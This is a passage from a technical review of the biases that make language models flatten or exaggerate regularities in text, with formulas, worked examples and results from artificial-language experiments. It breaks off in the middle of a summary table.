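The permanent penalty harmed loss and grammar, but it also allowed an alternative strategy to develop earlier, at around 6,000 steps. This strategy may have resembled treating the sentence as an unordered bag of words. The brief penalty produced a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, although this advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred, so one strategy can delay or even block another.

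The experiment is weaker evidence that the simpler strategy wins. Chen and colleagues treat syntactic attention as the simple strategy, partly because measures of the network's complexity fell just before that strategy appeared. But a bag of words is simpler if simplicity is measured by the number of words that must interact. Which strategy counts as simpler depends on the measure, and researchers usually choose the measure after seeing the result.

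### Sentences that decide between two rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to predict the next word in artificial English. The training data included statements paired with their question forms. A model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). Both rules move the same "does" here, and every question in the training data was also compatible with both. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

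The training data could also include statements that the model only had to copy. All 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when there were no such statements, or when none of them had a clause between the subject and its verb. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. A model must track which verb belongs to which noun to predict the words after an interrupting clause, and it evidently applied what it learned from these statements to questions.

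When only 1% of the copied statements had an interrupting clause, the models reliably learned the linear rule, as long as those few statements varied enough in structure. With more even mixtures, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and some kept switching. All of them still answered questions like those in training perfectly. Random differences between runs can therefore produce large, systematic errors in opposite directions, as well as small scattered ones.

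Qin and colleagues' experiments challenge the idea that a simple rule displaces a complex one whenever both fit the training examples of a task. The linear rule fitted every training question, but evidence from other sentences could still lead a model to the hierarchical rule. They caution that results from such small artificial tasks may not carry over to larger models.

### From one label to every next token

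The image classifiers and the MNLI models received one label per example, in data where the shortcut usually worked. A base model incurs a loss at every token of a much more varied corpus, including tokens where a shortcut fails.

For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject is plural, but a model that looks only at the nearest noun would predict "is". Suppose the subject always gives the right form, and the nearest noun gives the right one except in a share $\varepsilon$ of sentences. A model that uses only the nearest noun does best by giving that noun's form a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. Its extra loss per verb, compared with a model that uses the subject, is

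$$-\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

| Share of sentences where the cues conflict | Extra loss per verb (nats) | Probability of the wrong form when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.999 |

As conflicts between the cues become rarer, the shortcut adds less to the average loss, but the error on each conflict grows. Like the trigram model discussed earlier, this model is perfectly calibrated in every row.

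But starvation is incomplete as long as the cues sometimes conflict. If the model can already identify the subject, the average push towards using it is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, compared with ½ before the model has learned either cue. At a conflict rate of 1%, the push stays at about 0.02 until the model starts to use the subject, whereas it fades to zero if the cues always agree. Since even rare exceptions occur many times in a large corpus, a large base model should eventually overcome most such shortcuts.

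Memorisation could remove this push, as it probably did in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the noisy cue. A base model trained on most of its corpus only once or a few times has less opportunity to memorise exceptions, unless they occur in passages repeated many times.

A base model can learn a neglected cue only from errors that the cue would have prevented, so the unpredictability of text protects against neglect less than it may seem to. That unpredictability keeps the model's loss from approaching zero, so its gradients never vanish. But if writers choose between "begin" and "start" at random, the resulting errors average out and don't help the model learn the cue.

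Even a large penalty may not make a model learn the complex cue if that cue is hard to discover. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a list of connections forming several paths from one starting point and asked them to write out the path to a stated goal. During training, a model predicts each step after seeing the correct earlier ones, so it can get most steps right by looking up which point comes next. Only the first step requires tracing the path back from the goal. Because the look-up already fits the later steps, the model doesn't learn from them to trace the whole path, as it otherwise might have. Transformers and Mamba models both failed, even on new problems of the same kind as those in training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

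With five paths, a model that cannot find the right first step does best by giving each option a probability of 0.2. This flattening persists despite an extra loss of 1.6 nats at that step in every problem. The shortcut doesn't predict the first step, so the model has nothing to exaggerate there.

Exaggeration should occur where a shortcut gives a definite answer and almost never fails in the corpus. A well-known riddle is a likely example. Recalling the stock answer and working it out produce the same words nearly everywhere the riddle appears, so a base model may learn only to recall it. If a detail is changed so that the answer reverses, the model will probably still give the stock answer far too much probability. The error should shrink as altered versions become more common in the training text, or as other passages teach the same reasoning.

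## Which regularities of text should be flattened or exaggerated

When a model misses a regularity, the biases described so far suggest that it falls back on a simpler pattern. We can write this as a mixture:

$$q = (1-w)\,p + w\,s$$

Here $q$ is the distribution the model has learned, $p$ is the true distribution given the whole context, and $s$ is a simpler distribution that uses only the last few words. The weight $w$ runs from 0, for a perfect model, to 1, for a model that ignores everything before those words.

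### One error in two directions

Take "salt and" in a chemistry text, and suppose $w$ is 0.1. The true probability of "water" is 0.9, but the last two words alone would give it only 0.01. The true probability of "pepper" is 0.02, and the last two words alone would give it 0.6. The mixture gives

$$\text{water: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.81 \qquad \text{pepper: } 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.078$$

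"Water" loses a tenth of its probability, and the probability of "pepper" is almost four times too high. The same error flattens the chemistry cue and exaggerates the stock phrase. Subtracting $p$ from both sides of the mixture gives $q - p = w(s-p)$, so a word gains probability when it is more likely given the short context than given the full context, and loses probability when it is less likely.

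The mixture gives every word at least $1-w$ times its true probability, which here means a loss of at most 0.105 nats. It can overestimate a word's probability by a much larger factor, with no similar limit. If the true probability of "pepper" were 0.0001, the mixture would give it about 0.06, which is 600 times too high.

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about easy wins implies that the weight should vary with context. It is probably close to 0 where the deciding cue is easy to learn and close to 1 where the model cannot use it. A model that uses the chemistry cue fully in nine passages out of ten and misses it in the tenth would also give "water" an average probability of 0.81, so averages over many passages cannot distinguish partial use of the cue in every passage from occasional failure to use it.

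### Interpolation and back-off

Before neural networks became standard, engineers built such mixtures on purpose. An n-gram model that relies only on counts gives zero probability to any run of words missing from its corpus, so its log loss becomes infinite if one appears. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation avoids this by taking a weighted average, with fixed weights, of the predictions from single words, pairs, triples and so on. Katz back-off instead uses the longest run with a nonzero count. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that in later versions the weights depend on the context, so that long runs get more weight when there are enough examples of them.

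How much weight should the simpler distribution get? Suppose a learner expects the true distribution to lie somewhere around $s$, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it had already made $A$ observations. Under standard assumptions (a Dirichlet prior), after $N$ real observations its best prediction gives $s$ a weight of

$$w = \frac{A}{N+A}$$

and gives the rest to the observed frequencies. With $A = 100$, the weight is 0.5 after 100 observations, 0.1 after 900 and 0.01 after 9,900. Since the observed frequencies equal $p$ on average, this is the mixture model again.

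An ideal learner would therefore flatten rare contexts too. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the worst case. With $d$ possible next words and $n$ examples, the best method based on counts alone can leave a KL divergence of about $(d-1)/(2n)$. A suitable mixture does no worse than the smaller of that value and the divergence between $p$ and $s$. Suppose there are 11 possible words and $s$ is 0.02 nats from the truth. After 100 examples, the worst-case divergence for counts is about 0.05 nats, so $s$ is the safer guide. After 1,000, it is about 0.005 nats, so the counts are safer. Flattening in contexts with few examples is therefore not a sign of bias by itself, and the predictions below concern flattening that persists when examples are plentiful or that depends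 on how complex the cue is.

Small transformers can learn on their own to combine evidence from contexts of different lengths. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The rules changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer them from the sequence itself. It did so with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier places resembling the current one and copies what came next. D'Angelo and colleagues show that partial matches also contribute, whereas earlier analyses had treated the circuit as counting only exact matches. Each matching symbol multiplies a place's weight by $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is learned in training.

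If $\beta$ is 3, a place where both symbols match has a weight of about 403, compared with 20 where one matches and 1 where neither does. With ten half matches and fifty non-matches, one full match supplies 62% of the prediction, and ten full matches would supply 94%. The circuit therefore relies gradually more on partial matches and non-matches as full matches become scarce. When contexts with the same latest symbol had related continuations, the trained models gave more weight to a match on that symbol than to a match on the one before it. These results concern rules inferred within a sequence, and a base model may handle the statistics stored in its weights differently.

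### Choosing the simpler distribution

The predictions depend on $s$. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, use the same mixture formula but make $s$ nearly uniform over the vocabulary. They argue that log loss severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs, so the model gives every word a little. With 50,000 words, a uniform $s$ gives "pepper" 0.00002, and the mixture lowers the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.018, whereas the short-context version raised it to 0.078. Both versions give "water" 0.81, so a test that checks only the most likely word cannot distinguish them.

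The prediction $s$ can also use too little context. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) repeats a textbook example in which a corpus often mentions San Francisco. "Francisco" then has a high overall frequency, and mixing in that frequency raises its probability after many words, although it hardly ever follows anything except "San". A base model has many examples from which to learn this two-word rule, so it should seldom make the mistake. For a large model, the sensible choice of $s$ is therefore a prediction from the last several tokens.

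### The predictions

With that choice of $s$, the biases from the four preceding sections give the following predictions:

| Regularity | Bias that bears on it | Predicted error | Change with scale and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exceptions to a general rule | Short descriptions; common patterns first | Flattens the exception and exaggerates the rule | Shrinks as the exception occurs more often |
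| Sums and remainders | Low sensitivity; short descriptions disagree | Flattens the exact digits but not the rough size | Shrinks slowly, faster if the text shows the steps |
| Long-range dependence | Low-order statistics; displacement by simple cues | Flattens | Sets in at greater distances as the corpus grows |
| Sharp, low-entropy contexts | None for sharpness itself | Flattens only if the deciding cue is rare or complex | Disappears early for common templates |
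| Well-formed but rare sentences | Low-order statistics | Too low if neighbouring words are an unusual pair, too high if only the whole is unusual | Shrinks, most slowly for the rarest word pairs |
| Frequent local phrases | Low-order statistics; displacement by simple cues | Exaggerates where a distant cue should overrule the phrase | Shrinks as models grow and counterexamples accumulate |
| Repetition | Short descriptions and low-order statistics disagree | Too many immediate loops, or too few returns of distant words | Distant returns improve; no clear prediction for loops |

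### Distant cues and local phrases

The firmest predictions are that models flatten long-range dependence and exaggerate local phrases, both effects of the same error. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often distant text matters. They collected places where one of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters confidently predicted the right next token, then looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave the same result. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80% of cases. Matching the model's whole distribution, not just its top choice, took more context.

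Vakilian and colleagues argue that training on such text biases models towards words that can be predicted from nearby context. The figure is probably too high for text in general, because they excluded every token the models got wrong, including any the models missed because they lacked distant information. An imbalance in the training text causes lasting errors only if the model's capacity, data or training time is limited.

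Measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues indicate how much the neglected cues could improve prediction. In TinyStories, each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the uncertainty that further context could still remove, and in Wikipedia text it removes about a sixth. Their theory says that the amount of training text limits how far back a model can use context, so enlarging the model without adding text should not extend that distance.

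If a model mixes in too much of the short-context prediction, subtracting some of it should help. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) tested this by subtracting log probabilities. In one example, a sentence compares ballad metre with "common", and the next word should be "metre". GPT-2 gave "metre" a probability of 0.6% with the full context and 0.00014% with only the last few words. Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions raised it to 16.2%. On LAMBADA, a test in which people can guess a passage's last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence, the method raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from 57% to 74%. The best subtraction strength fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, as we would expect if larger models flatten distant cues less. Vakilian and colleagues apply a related correction only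 where the two predictions differ markedly, and it improved answers to questions about long texts in all four models tested.

These gains are weaker evidence of underfitting than they seem. LAMBADA contains only passages where the answer depends on distant text, so even a perfect model of ordinary text would do better on it after a correction that raises the probability of words the last sentence does not suggest. The correction would show underfitting only if it also reduced log loss on ordinary, unselected text.

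### Where the biases disagree or are silent

The best interpolation and the two-part code described earlier give different curves for a rare exception, such as the plural "oxen", which breaks the general rule of adding "-s" or "-es". With $A = 100$, interpolation would still give the rule a tenth of the weight after 900 occurrences of the plural and a hundredth after 9,900. The two-part code minimises total length, so it switches to the exception at some threshold and then applies it fully. Sensitivity gives no prediction here, because the word "ox" alone determines the plural.

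Sums can distinguish a bias towards low sensitivity from a bias towards short descriptions. The last few tokens before the answer give almost no information about its last digit, so $s$ gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. If the bias is towards low sensitivity, $w$ should rise with the number of terms, and the probability of the correct last digit should fall towards 0.1 while the first digit stays fairly accurate. For the sum's remainder after division by 3, the probability would fall towards 1/3. A bias towards short programs predicts no such decline, because a program that adds thirty numbers is hardly longer than one that adds three.

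A model won't necessarily flatten a sharp distribution, even though a sharp peak has the most probability to lose. For example, a line of boilerplate that appears millions of times has one continuation and takes very few bits to describe. A model that gave this continuation a probability of only 0.9 would incur a loss of 0.105 nats at every occurrence, which is an easy error to correct. Hewitt and colleagues instead assume more smoothing in sharp contexts than in broad ones, though they call this probably their most tenuous assumption.

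Rarity doesn't measure simplicity either. "The bridge was born in the soup" is a very rare sentence made of mostly ordinary word pairs, so a model that relies on short contexts should give it too high a probability. A sensible sentence about an obscure mineral may contain word pairs that hardly ever occur, so the model should give it too low a probability. The cap on losses limits how low this can be. With $w$ at 0.1, a twenty-token sentence keeps at least $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of its true probability. For the model to underestimate rarer sentences more severely, $w$ must be larger for them. Since every imperfect model underestimates the probability of real text on average, the informative comparison is between equally rare sentences with ordinary and unusual word pairs.

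Repetition is the hardest case. A phrase repeated many times has a very short description, so a bias towards simple strings should make a model produce too many loops. A character's name returning after a hundred words is also easy to describe, but the model has to retrieve it from far back because the last few words don't help predict it. A bias towards short contexts should therefore produce too few such returns. Induction heads complicate both predictions because they make copying easy for a transformer. In plain samples from GPT-2, Whitammer and colleagues found slightly fewer texts ending in loops than among human articles (0.22% against 0.28%). They also found fewer words that recurred at least 50 tokens after their first use (12.9% against 16.0%). These results favour the short-context prediction, at least for one old model. Newer evidence is in "Tests on the text a model generates".

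### How the account could fit any result

If we may choose $s$ after seeing the errors, the mixture can explain any of them. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{q-(1-w)\,p}{w}$$

and this is a valid distribution as long as $w$ is large enough. In the bread example at the start, the true probabilities of "hot", "warm" and "cold" were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the exaggerating model gave 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Setting $w$ to 0.5 produces an $s$ of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. We could call this the stock association between ovens and heat, and the exaggeration would then count as a success for the theory. The flattening model, which errs the other way on every word, fits just as well with the average over similar contexts as its $s$.

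Many notions of a simpler prediction are plausible, and not all of them involve shorter contexts. For example, Balasundaram and colleagues improve a model of word pairs by borrowing from words with similar meanings, so that the words seen after "big" help to predict what follows "enormous". We can also choose a measure of simplicity to fit the result. If a model fails at long sums, we can say that the answer is sensitive to small changes in the input, and if it succeeds, we can say that addition has a short program.

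To avoid this, we have to fix $s$ and the measure before looking at the errors. One option is to define $s$ as the model's own prediction from the last 20 tokens. Under the mixture, the error $q-p$ must then be the same positive fraction of $s-p$ for every word in a given context. If we test this by estimating $p$ from corpus counts, an estimate that is too high for some word makes both differences too low, so they correlate even when the model has no bias. We can remove this artefact by estimating $p$ for each difference from a different half of the corpus, or by using an artificial language, where $p$ is known exactly.

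The account would lose support if models underestimated the probability of words that the short context favours too strongly as often as they overestimated it. It would also lose support if larger models trained on more text relied more on short contexts, or if the last digit of a sum were no harder to predict with thirty terms than with three. Errors that change direction from one training run to the next would suggest chance instead, which "Telling learning bias from noise, architecture, data and character" examines.

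Izzo reports that models fit some short and very common contexts badly when many different words can follow (described in full in "Tests against the text a model was trained on"). This conflicts with a bias towards low-order statistics, which predicts that such contexts should be among the easiest to fit. A defender of that prediction could reply that a list of thousands of possible next words, each with its own frequency, takes many bits to describe. That may be true, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction unless it also holds for contexts chosen in advance by the length of their lists.

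## Tests in artificial languages whose true probabilities are known

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, or how much of a model's average loss comes from the entropy of English, which no model can avoid.

Researchers can measure the size and direction of every error in a model's probabilities by building the language themselves. They choose a rule that gives every string an exact probability, generate training text from it, train a new model on that text, and compare the model's probabilities with the correct ones. However, an artificial language may lack the structure that makes English hard.

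The choice of score still matters. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) re-examines a comparison of two models on small languages, such as one whose strings are a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. The models had seemed about equally good on a test that covered only the 25 most frequent strings, but a more comprehensive test showed substantial gaps between them.

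### A language made by a language model

LeBrun and colleagues wanted an artificial language that resembled English, so they trained GPT2-medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2, from random weights on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language. They sampled at a temperature of 0.85, which means dividing the model's scores by 0.85 before converting them to probabilities. This sharpens every distribution. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of any sentence. For example, "So what's going to happen?" has a log probability of −17.4, or a probability of about one in 36 million.

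New models then learned this language from a million sampled sentences. On 500,000 fresh sentences, transformers and an LSTM all gave most sentences too little probability. The average error has to be negative, as shown at the start, so it is more informative that the models underestimated the probability of rare sentences more severely than that of common ones. Rare sentences tend to be long, and errors add up over a sentence, but long sentences had larger errors than their length alone would produce.

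After about five passes through the training sentences, GPT2-medium matched their true probabilities almost exactly, for both common and rare sentences. It still assigned too little probability to new sentences, especially the rarest ones. The model could therefore represent the right probabilities for particular sentences but did not generalize to new ones.

As LeBrun and colleagues trained models on more data, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The training used 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences, 30 million in all. GPT2-medium's average perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on new sentences was 25.4 after training on one million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million.

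The new GPT2-medium had the same architecture as the model that defined the language, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the language exactly. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why the error levelled off. A GPT2-medium already trained on real web text did better than 21.6, reaching 20.9 after further training on only one million sentences. The remaining error therefore depends partly on the initial weights and the length of training. However, the pretrained models also underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences the most.

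### Where the missing probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that underestimates the probability of some strings must overestimate that of others. LeBrun and colleagues found no overestimation among common sentences. They then altered the test sentences with up to 30 random edits, each swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token. The model trained on 30 million sentences gave lightly edited sentences roughly correct probabilities but greatly overestimated heavily edited ones. It also overestimated strings of random tokens. Among strings with the same true probability, it underestimated those sampled from the language and overestimated scrambled ones. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that the models spread probability too evenly over the possible strings.

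The short-context mixture from the previous section does not clearly predict this result. Scrambling creates word pairs that hardly ever occur, so a prediction from the last few words would also give most scrambled strings a very low probability. The result fits better with Hewitt and colleagues' version, in which the model mixes in a nearly uniform distribution.

Some of the overestimation is unavoidable for any learner, though. Suppose that in some context one token has a true probability of one in a billion and another one in a trillion. A sample of thirty million sentences will almost certainly contain neither token in that context, so a learner can't tell from the sample which is rarer. If it gives both the same intermediate probability, it greatly overestimates the second. Such errors should appear in heavily scrambled strings, which contain many extremely improbable tokens.

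### Predictable languages and a blind spot

LeBrun and colleagues also varied how predictable the language was by setting the temperature to 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 or 1.15. Models trained on the more predictable languages made larger errors at nearly every level of sentence probability. The design allows several explanations for this, including that models flatten sharp distributions.

A lower temperature magnifies the differences between token scores. These differences are 1.6 times as large at 0.70 as at 1.15, so a new model that gets them wrong by the same percentage makes a larger absolute error. Sentences with the same probability also tend to be longer in more predictable languages. The trained models' perplexities were 11.6 at the lowest temperature and 290.7 at the highest, or about 2.5 and 5.7 nats per token. A sentence with a log probability of −100 would therefore have roughly 41 tokens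 in the most predictable language and 18 in the least predictable one, so errors could accumulate over more than twice as many tokens.

A more serious limitation is that a transformer defined the language, so it probably lacks whatever that transformer failed to learn from English. One sampled sentence mentions a woman "and her husband, elizabeth bailey". In English, "husband" makes "Elizabeth" very unlikely as the next name. If the artificial language mostly lacks this regularity, ignoring it barely makes a new model less accurate. The experiment can therefore reveal errors on patterns that the original transformer learned, but not on patterns that transformers in general miss. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their language is probably less structured than a natural one.

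### Numbers written in words

A language defined by a formula avoids this problem. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, used the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English. For example, 46,707 is "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". Each word is one token, and the whole language uses 32 words.

In each experiment they gave every number a probability, sampled a training set a tenth the size of the language, and trained a GPT-2-style model with 6.3 million parameters from scratch. Fewer than 1% of the strings these models generated were malformed. Two of the probability distributions were waves along the number line:

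$$p(x) = P_0\left(1+\sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the period and $P_0$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a period of 10, numbers ending in 2 or 3 are the most likely and numbers ending in 7 or 8 the least. With a period of 3, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3 are about 14 times as likely as numbers that leave a remainder of 2. Ranga and colleagues report these divergences from the true distributions:

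| Distribution | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Rising in a straight line | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave with period 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave with period 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The model learned the period-10 wave almost perfectly. For the period-3 wave it gave all numbers roughly equal probability, which is complete flattening.

The divergences are estimates, calculated as half the average squared log ratio of the true probabilities to the model's. This approximates the KL divergence well when the two distributions are close. A value of 0.007 corresponds to a typical error of about 12% in a number's probability. The formula is unreliable when the distributions are far apart. For example, a perfectly uniform model has an exact KL divergence of 0.30 nats from the period-3 wave, but the formula gives 0.21 if the test numbers come from the wave, as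 Ranga and colleagues describe, and 0.74 if they are spread evenly over the language. The reported 0.73 is very close to the uniform model's 0.74, so it supports their description of the failure, but it is a poor estimate of the KL divergence.

### Why the model learned only one of the waves

The model scored better on the period-10 wave than on the straight line, although the straight line's tiny probabilities near zero may have worsened its score on the line. Between zero and two million, the period-10 wave completes 200,000 cycles and the period-3 wave about 667,000. If such high numerical frequencies made a pattern hard to learn, the model should have failed on both waves and done far better on the straight line.

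When numbers are written in words, the last word determines a number's position in the period-10 wave. For example, "twelve" and "thirty two" both end in a word that stands for a final 2. The remainder after division by 3 depends on the sum of all the digits. The digits of 46,707 add up to 24, so it is divisible by 3, but changing "forty" to "fifty" raises the sum to 25 and the remainder to 1. Sensitivity in tokens, the number of single-word changes that would alter the answer, therefore predicts which wave the model fails to learn, while frequency along the number line does not.

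Sensitivity may not be the whole explanation, since these numbers have at most seven digits and Bhattamishra and colleagues' small transformers learned parity on up to 20 bits. Their networks received a definite label for each string, whereas the training text here provides only statistical evidence, which can reduce the loss by at most 0.30 nats per number. Tracking all but one of the digits reduces the loss by almost nothing, because the remainder is still nearly random without the missing digit, so gradient descent barely reinforces partial solutions.

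A cleaner test keeps the function the same and changes only how the numbers are written. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to divide whole numbers by 3 and round down. In long division, each step passes a remainder to the next digit. In a base divisible by 3, such as 6 or 12, that remainder depends only on the current digit, whereas in base 10 it also depends on the earlier digits. The transformers needed about a seventh as many training numbers in bases divisible by 3 as in other bases. The difficulty comes largely from the notation, and more data can overcome it on this task.

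*Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained to find the largest number that divides two others. In base 10, the models were correct only when the answer was a product of powers of 2 and 5, which they could recognise from the last digits. When the right answer was 15, they answered 5, using an easy cue and ignoring a harder one. In base 30, where the last digit also shows whether a number is divisible by 3, a one-layer model with fewer than 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% accuracy.

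But transformers sometimes learn remainders that depend on every digit. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) trained them to jump ahead in the Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. In an odd base, a number's remainder after division by a power of 2 depends on all its digits, yet models that read numbers in odd bases learned to sort them by these remainders. When the task was to convert numbers between bases, however, only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, although each had 700 million training examples. High sensitivity to the input makes failure more likely, but we can't predict from it which sensitive functions a transformer will eventually learn.

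### More parity, same error

A lack of examples could explain these failures, but adding examples of one pattern to a corpus also changes other things, such as the average length of its strings. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) separate these effects using probabilistic automata, which move between a fixed set of states and produce symbols with known probabilities. Their method generates text in which a chosen state or transition occurs an exact number of times, without changing the automaton's probabilities.

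One automaton mixed easy strings, which contained only a's, with hard strings, which had to contain an odd number of b's (a form of parity). As parity examples became more common, the transformer's KL divergence on parity stopped improving. The LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

This is strong evidence that rarity is not the only cause of underfitting. It also suggests that the transformer architecture contributes to this failure, since the LSTM learned from the same kind of text with the same objective. The experiment does not show what would happen with far more examples or a much larger transformer.

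Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also tested random automata with dozens of states. The relationship between frequency and error reversed when they controlled the number of occurrences instead of leaving it to chance. Without that control, the correlation between a pattern's frequency in a corpus and a model's error on it can therefore have the wrong sign, and this applies to studies of real text too.

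### The over-rated number one

Ranga and colleagues also found that even models trained on uniformly distributed numbers gave too much probability to short numbers that often appear inside longer ones, and most of all to "one".

Counting shows how a short-context prediction could cause this. In this language, 1,101,101 numbers begin with the word "one", but only one of them stops there. After an opening "one", the true probability that the number ends is therefore about 0.0000009. Across all positions, however, "one" is the last word about 10% of the times it occurs, as in "forty thousand and one". If the model gave a weight of just 0.00001 to a prediction based only on the previous word, the probability of ending after an opening "one" would become

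$$0.0000009 + 0.00001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0000019$$

or about twice its true value. For "sixty" the two probabilities are much closer, 0.0001 and 0.05, so the same weight would raise the probability by only about half a percent.

This error matches the prediction that models exaggerate frequent local phrases where a more distant cue should overrule them, though here the cue is the beginning of the text, only one word back. It also shows how relying even slightly on short contexts can make a model greatly overestimate the probability of a rare outcome. But it is not decisive evidence that the model relies on short contexts, because spreading the same tiny weight evenly over all 37 tokens in the vocabulary would also raise the probability of "one", by about 30%.

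### Information beyond the last few symbols

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested whether languages are harder to learn when the last few symbols are poor predictors of the next. They measured local entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given only a fixed number of preceding symbols.

Someya and colleagues first rearranged English sentences using fixed, reversible rules, such as reversing the word order or moving the tokens in even positions to the front. These rules keep each sentence's length and overall probability the same, so a perfect model would have the same average loss on every version. Transformers and LSTMs did worse on the versions with higher local entropy. They also did worse on random automata with higher local entropy, where the researchers could calculate the KL divergence exactly.

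Information theory connects this result to the mixture from the previous section. If $p$ is the true distribution given the whole context and $s$ is the best prediction from the last few symbols, then

$$\text{local entropy} - \text{entropy given the whole context} = \text{average } D_{KL}(p \,\|\, s)$$

When the entropy given the whole context stays fixed, as it did for the rearranged English, higher local entropy means that $s$ is further from the truth. Any model that puts some fixed weight on $s$ will therefore make larger errors, as Someya and colleagues found. The evidence from the automata is weaker. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite this study as an example of work that doesn't control for confounding factors.

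A model that prefers simpler predictions can still predict a complex pattern when the evidence for it is clear. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained a transformer on sequences from many simple and complex grammars with known probabilities. The model's predictions closely matched the simple grammar when the sequence came from one, and were closer to the complex grammar than to the simple one when the sequence came from a complex grammar. However, the model had seen both types in training, so it only had to recognise which type had produced the sequence.

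### When errors make output more or less varied

LeBrun and colleagues' conclusion that models spread probability too evenly might lead us to expect output that is too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, examine whether it is. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two tokens drawn independently after the same context are identical:

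$$C(q) = \sum_i q_i^2$$

In the bread example at the start, the true probabilities of "hot", "warm" and "cold" were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the collision probability is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. For the flattening model it is 0.445, so the output is over-dispersed, meaning more varied than it should be. For the exaggerating model it is 0.665, so the output is under-dispersed.

Now suppose that half of all training runs produce the flattening model and the other half the exaggerating one. The average probability of each word is exactly right, but the average collision probability is 0.555, slightly above the true value. Unbiased random error therefore makes output less varied on average. Skobelev and colleagues separate this effect from bias:

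$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The variance measures how much separately trained models differ, and $b_i$ is the average model probability of token $i$ minus its true probability. Only the last term can be negative, and it is negative when models tend to underestimate the probability of likely tokens. Average over-dispersion therefore requires bias, while variance alone can cause under-dispersion. If every run produced the flattening model, the three terms would be 0, 0.015 and −0.11, for a total of −0.095.

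Skobelev and colleagues measured all three terms in two artificial languages. One had 1,024 tokens, and each next token depended on the previous 16 through a formula the models could represent exactly. They trained 100 models from random weights at each of 100 sample sizes, from 32,000 to a million sequences. Before training, the models' output was far too varied, with a collision probability about a quarter of the true value. After training, it was too varied only at the smallest sample sizes and not varied enough at most of the others.

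However, the last term was negative at every sample size. On average, the models still gave too little probability to likely tokens, but at most sizes the variance and squared bias outweighed this. A model's output can therefore vary too little in content even though its probabilities are biased towards flattening on average, so measuring variety alone can hide that bias.

The other language had 50,000 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues trained models to concentrate on 32 common tokens, then trained them on 500 to a million examples of the language. Their output was under-dispersed. With 500 examples, the collision probability was about 4.5 times the true value, mostly because the models differed so much from one another. More data brought both groups closer to the correct level of variety. As Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point,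 because the languages and model sizes also differed.

These results are compatible with those of LeBrun and colleagues. Collision probability depends mostly on likely tokens, whereas the scrambled sentences contained many extremely unlikely ones. A model can give too much probability to a few likely tokens and to nearly impossible ones, and too little to plausible tokens in between.

### How the predictions did

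The table compares these results with the predictions from the previous section.

| Regularity | Predicted error | Result in artificial languages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and remainders | Flattens exact answers | Flattened the period-3 wave completely; error on parity stopped shrinking | Supported, though transformers learned some remainders |
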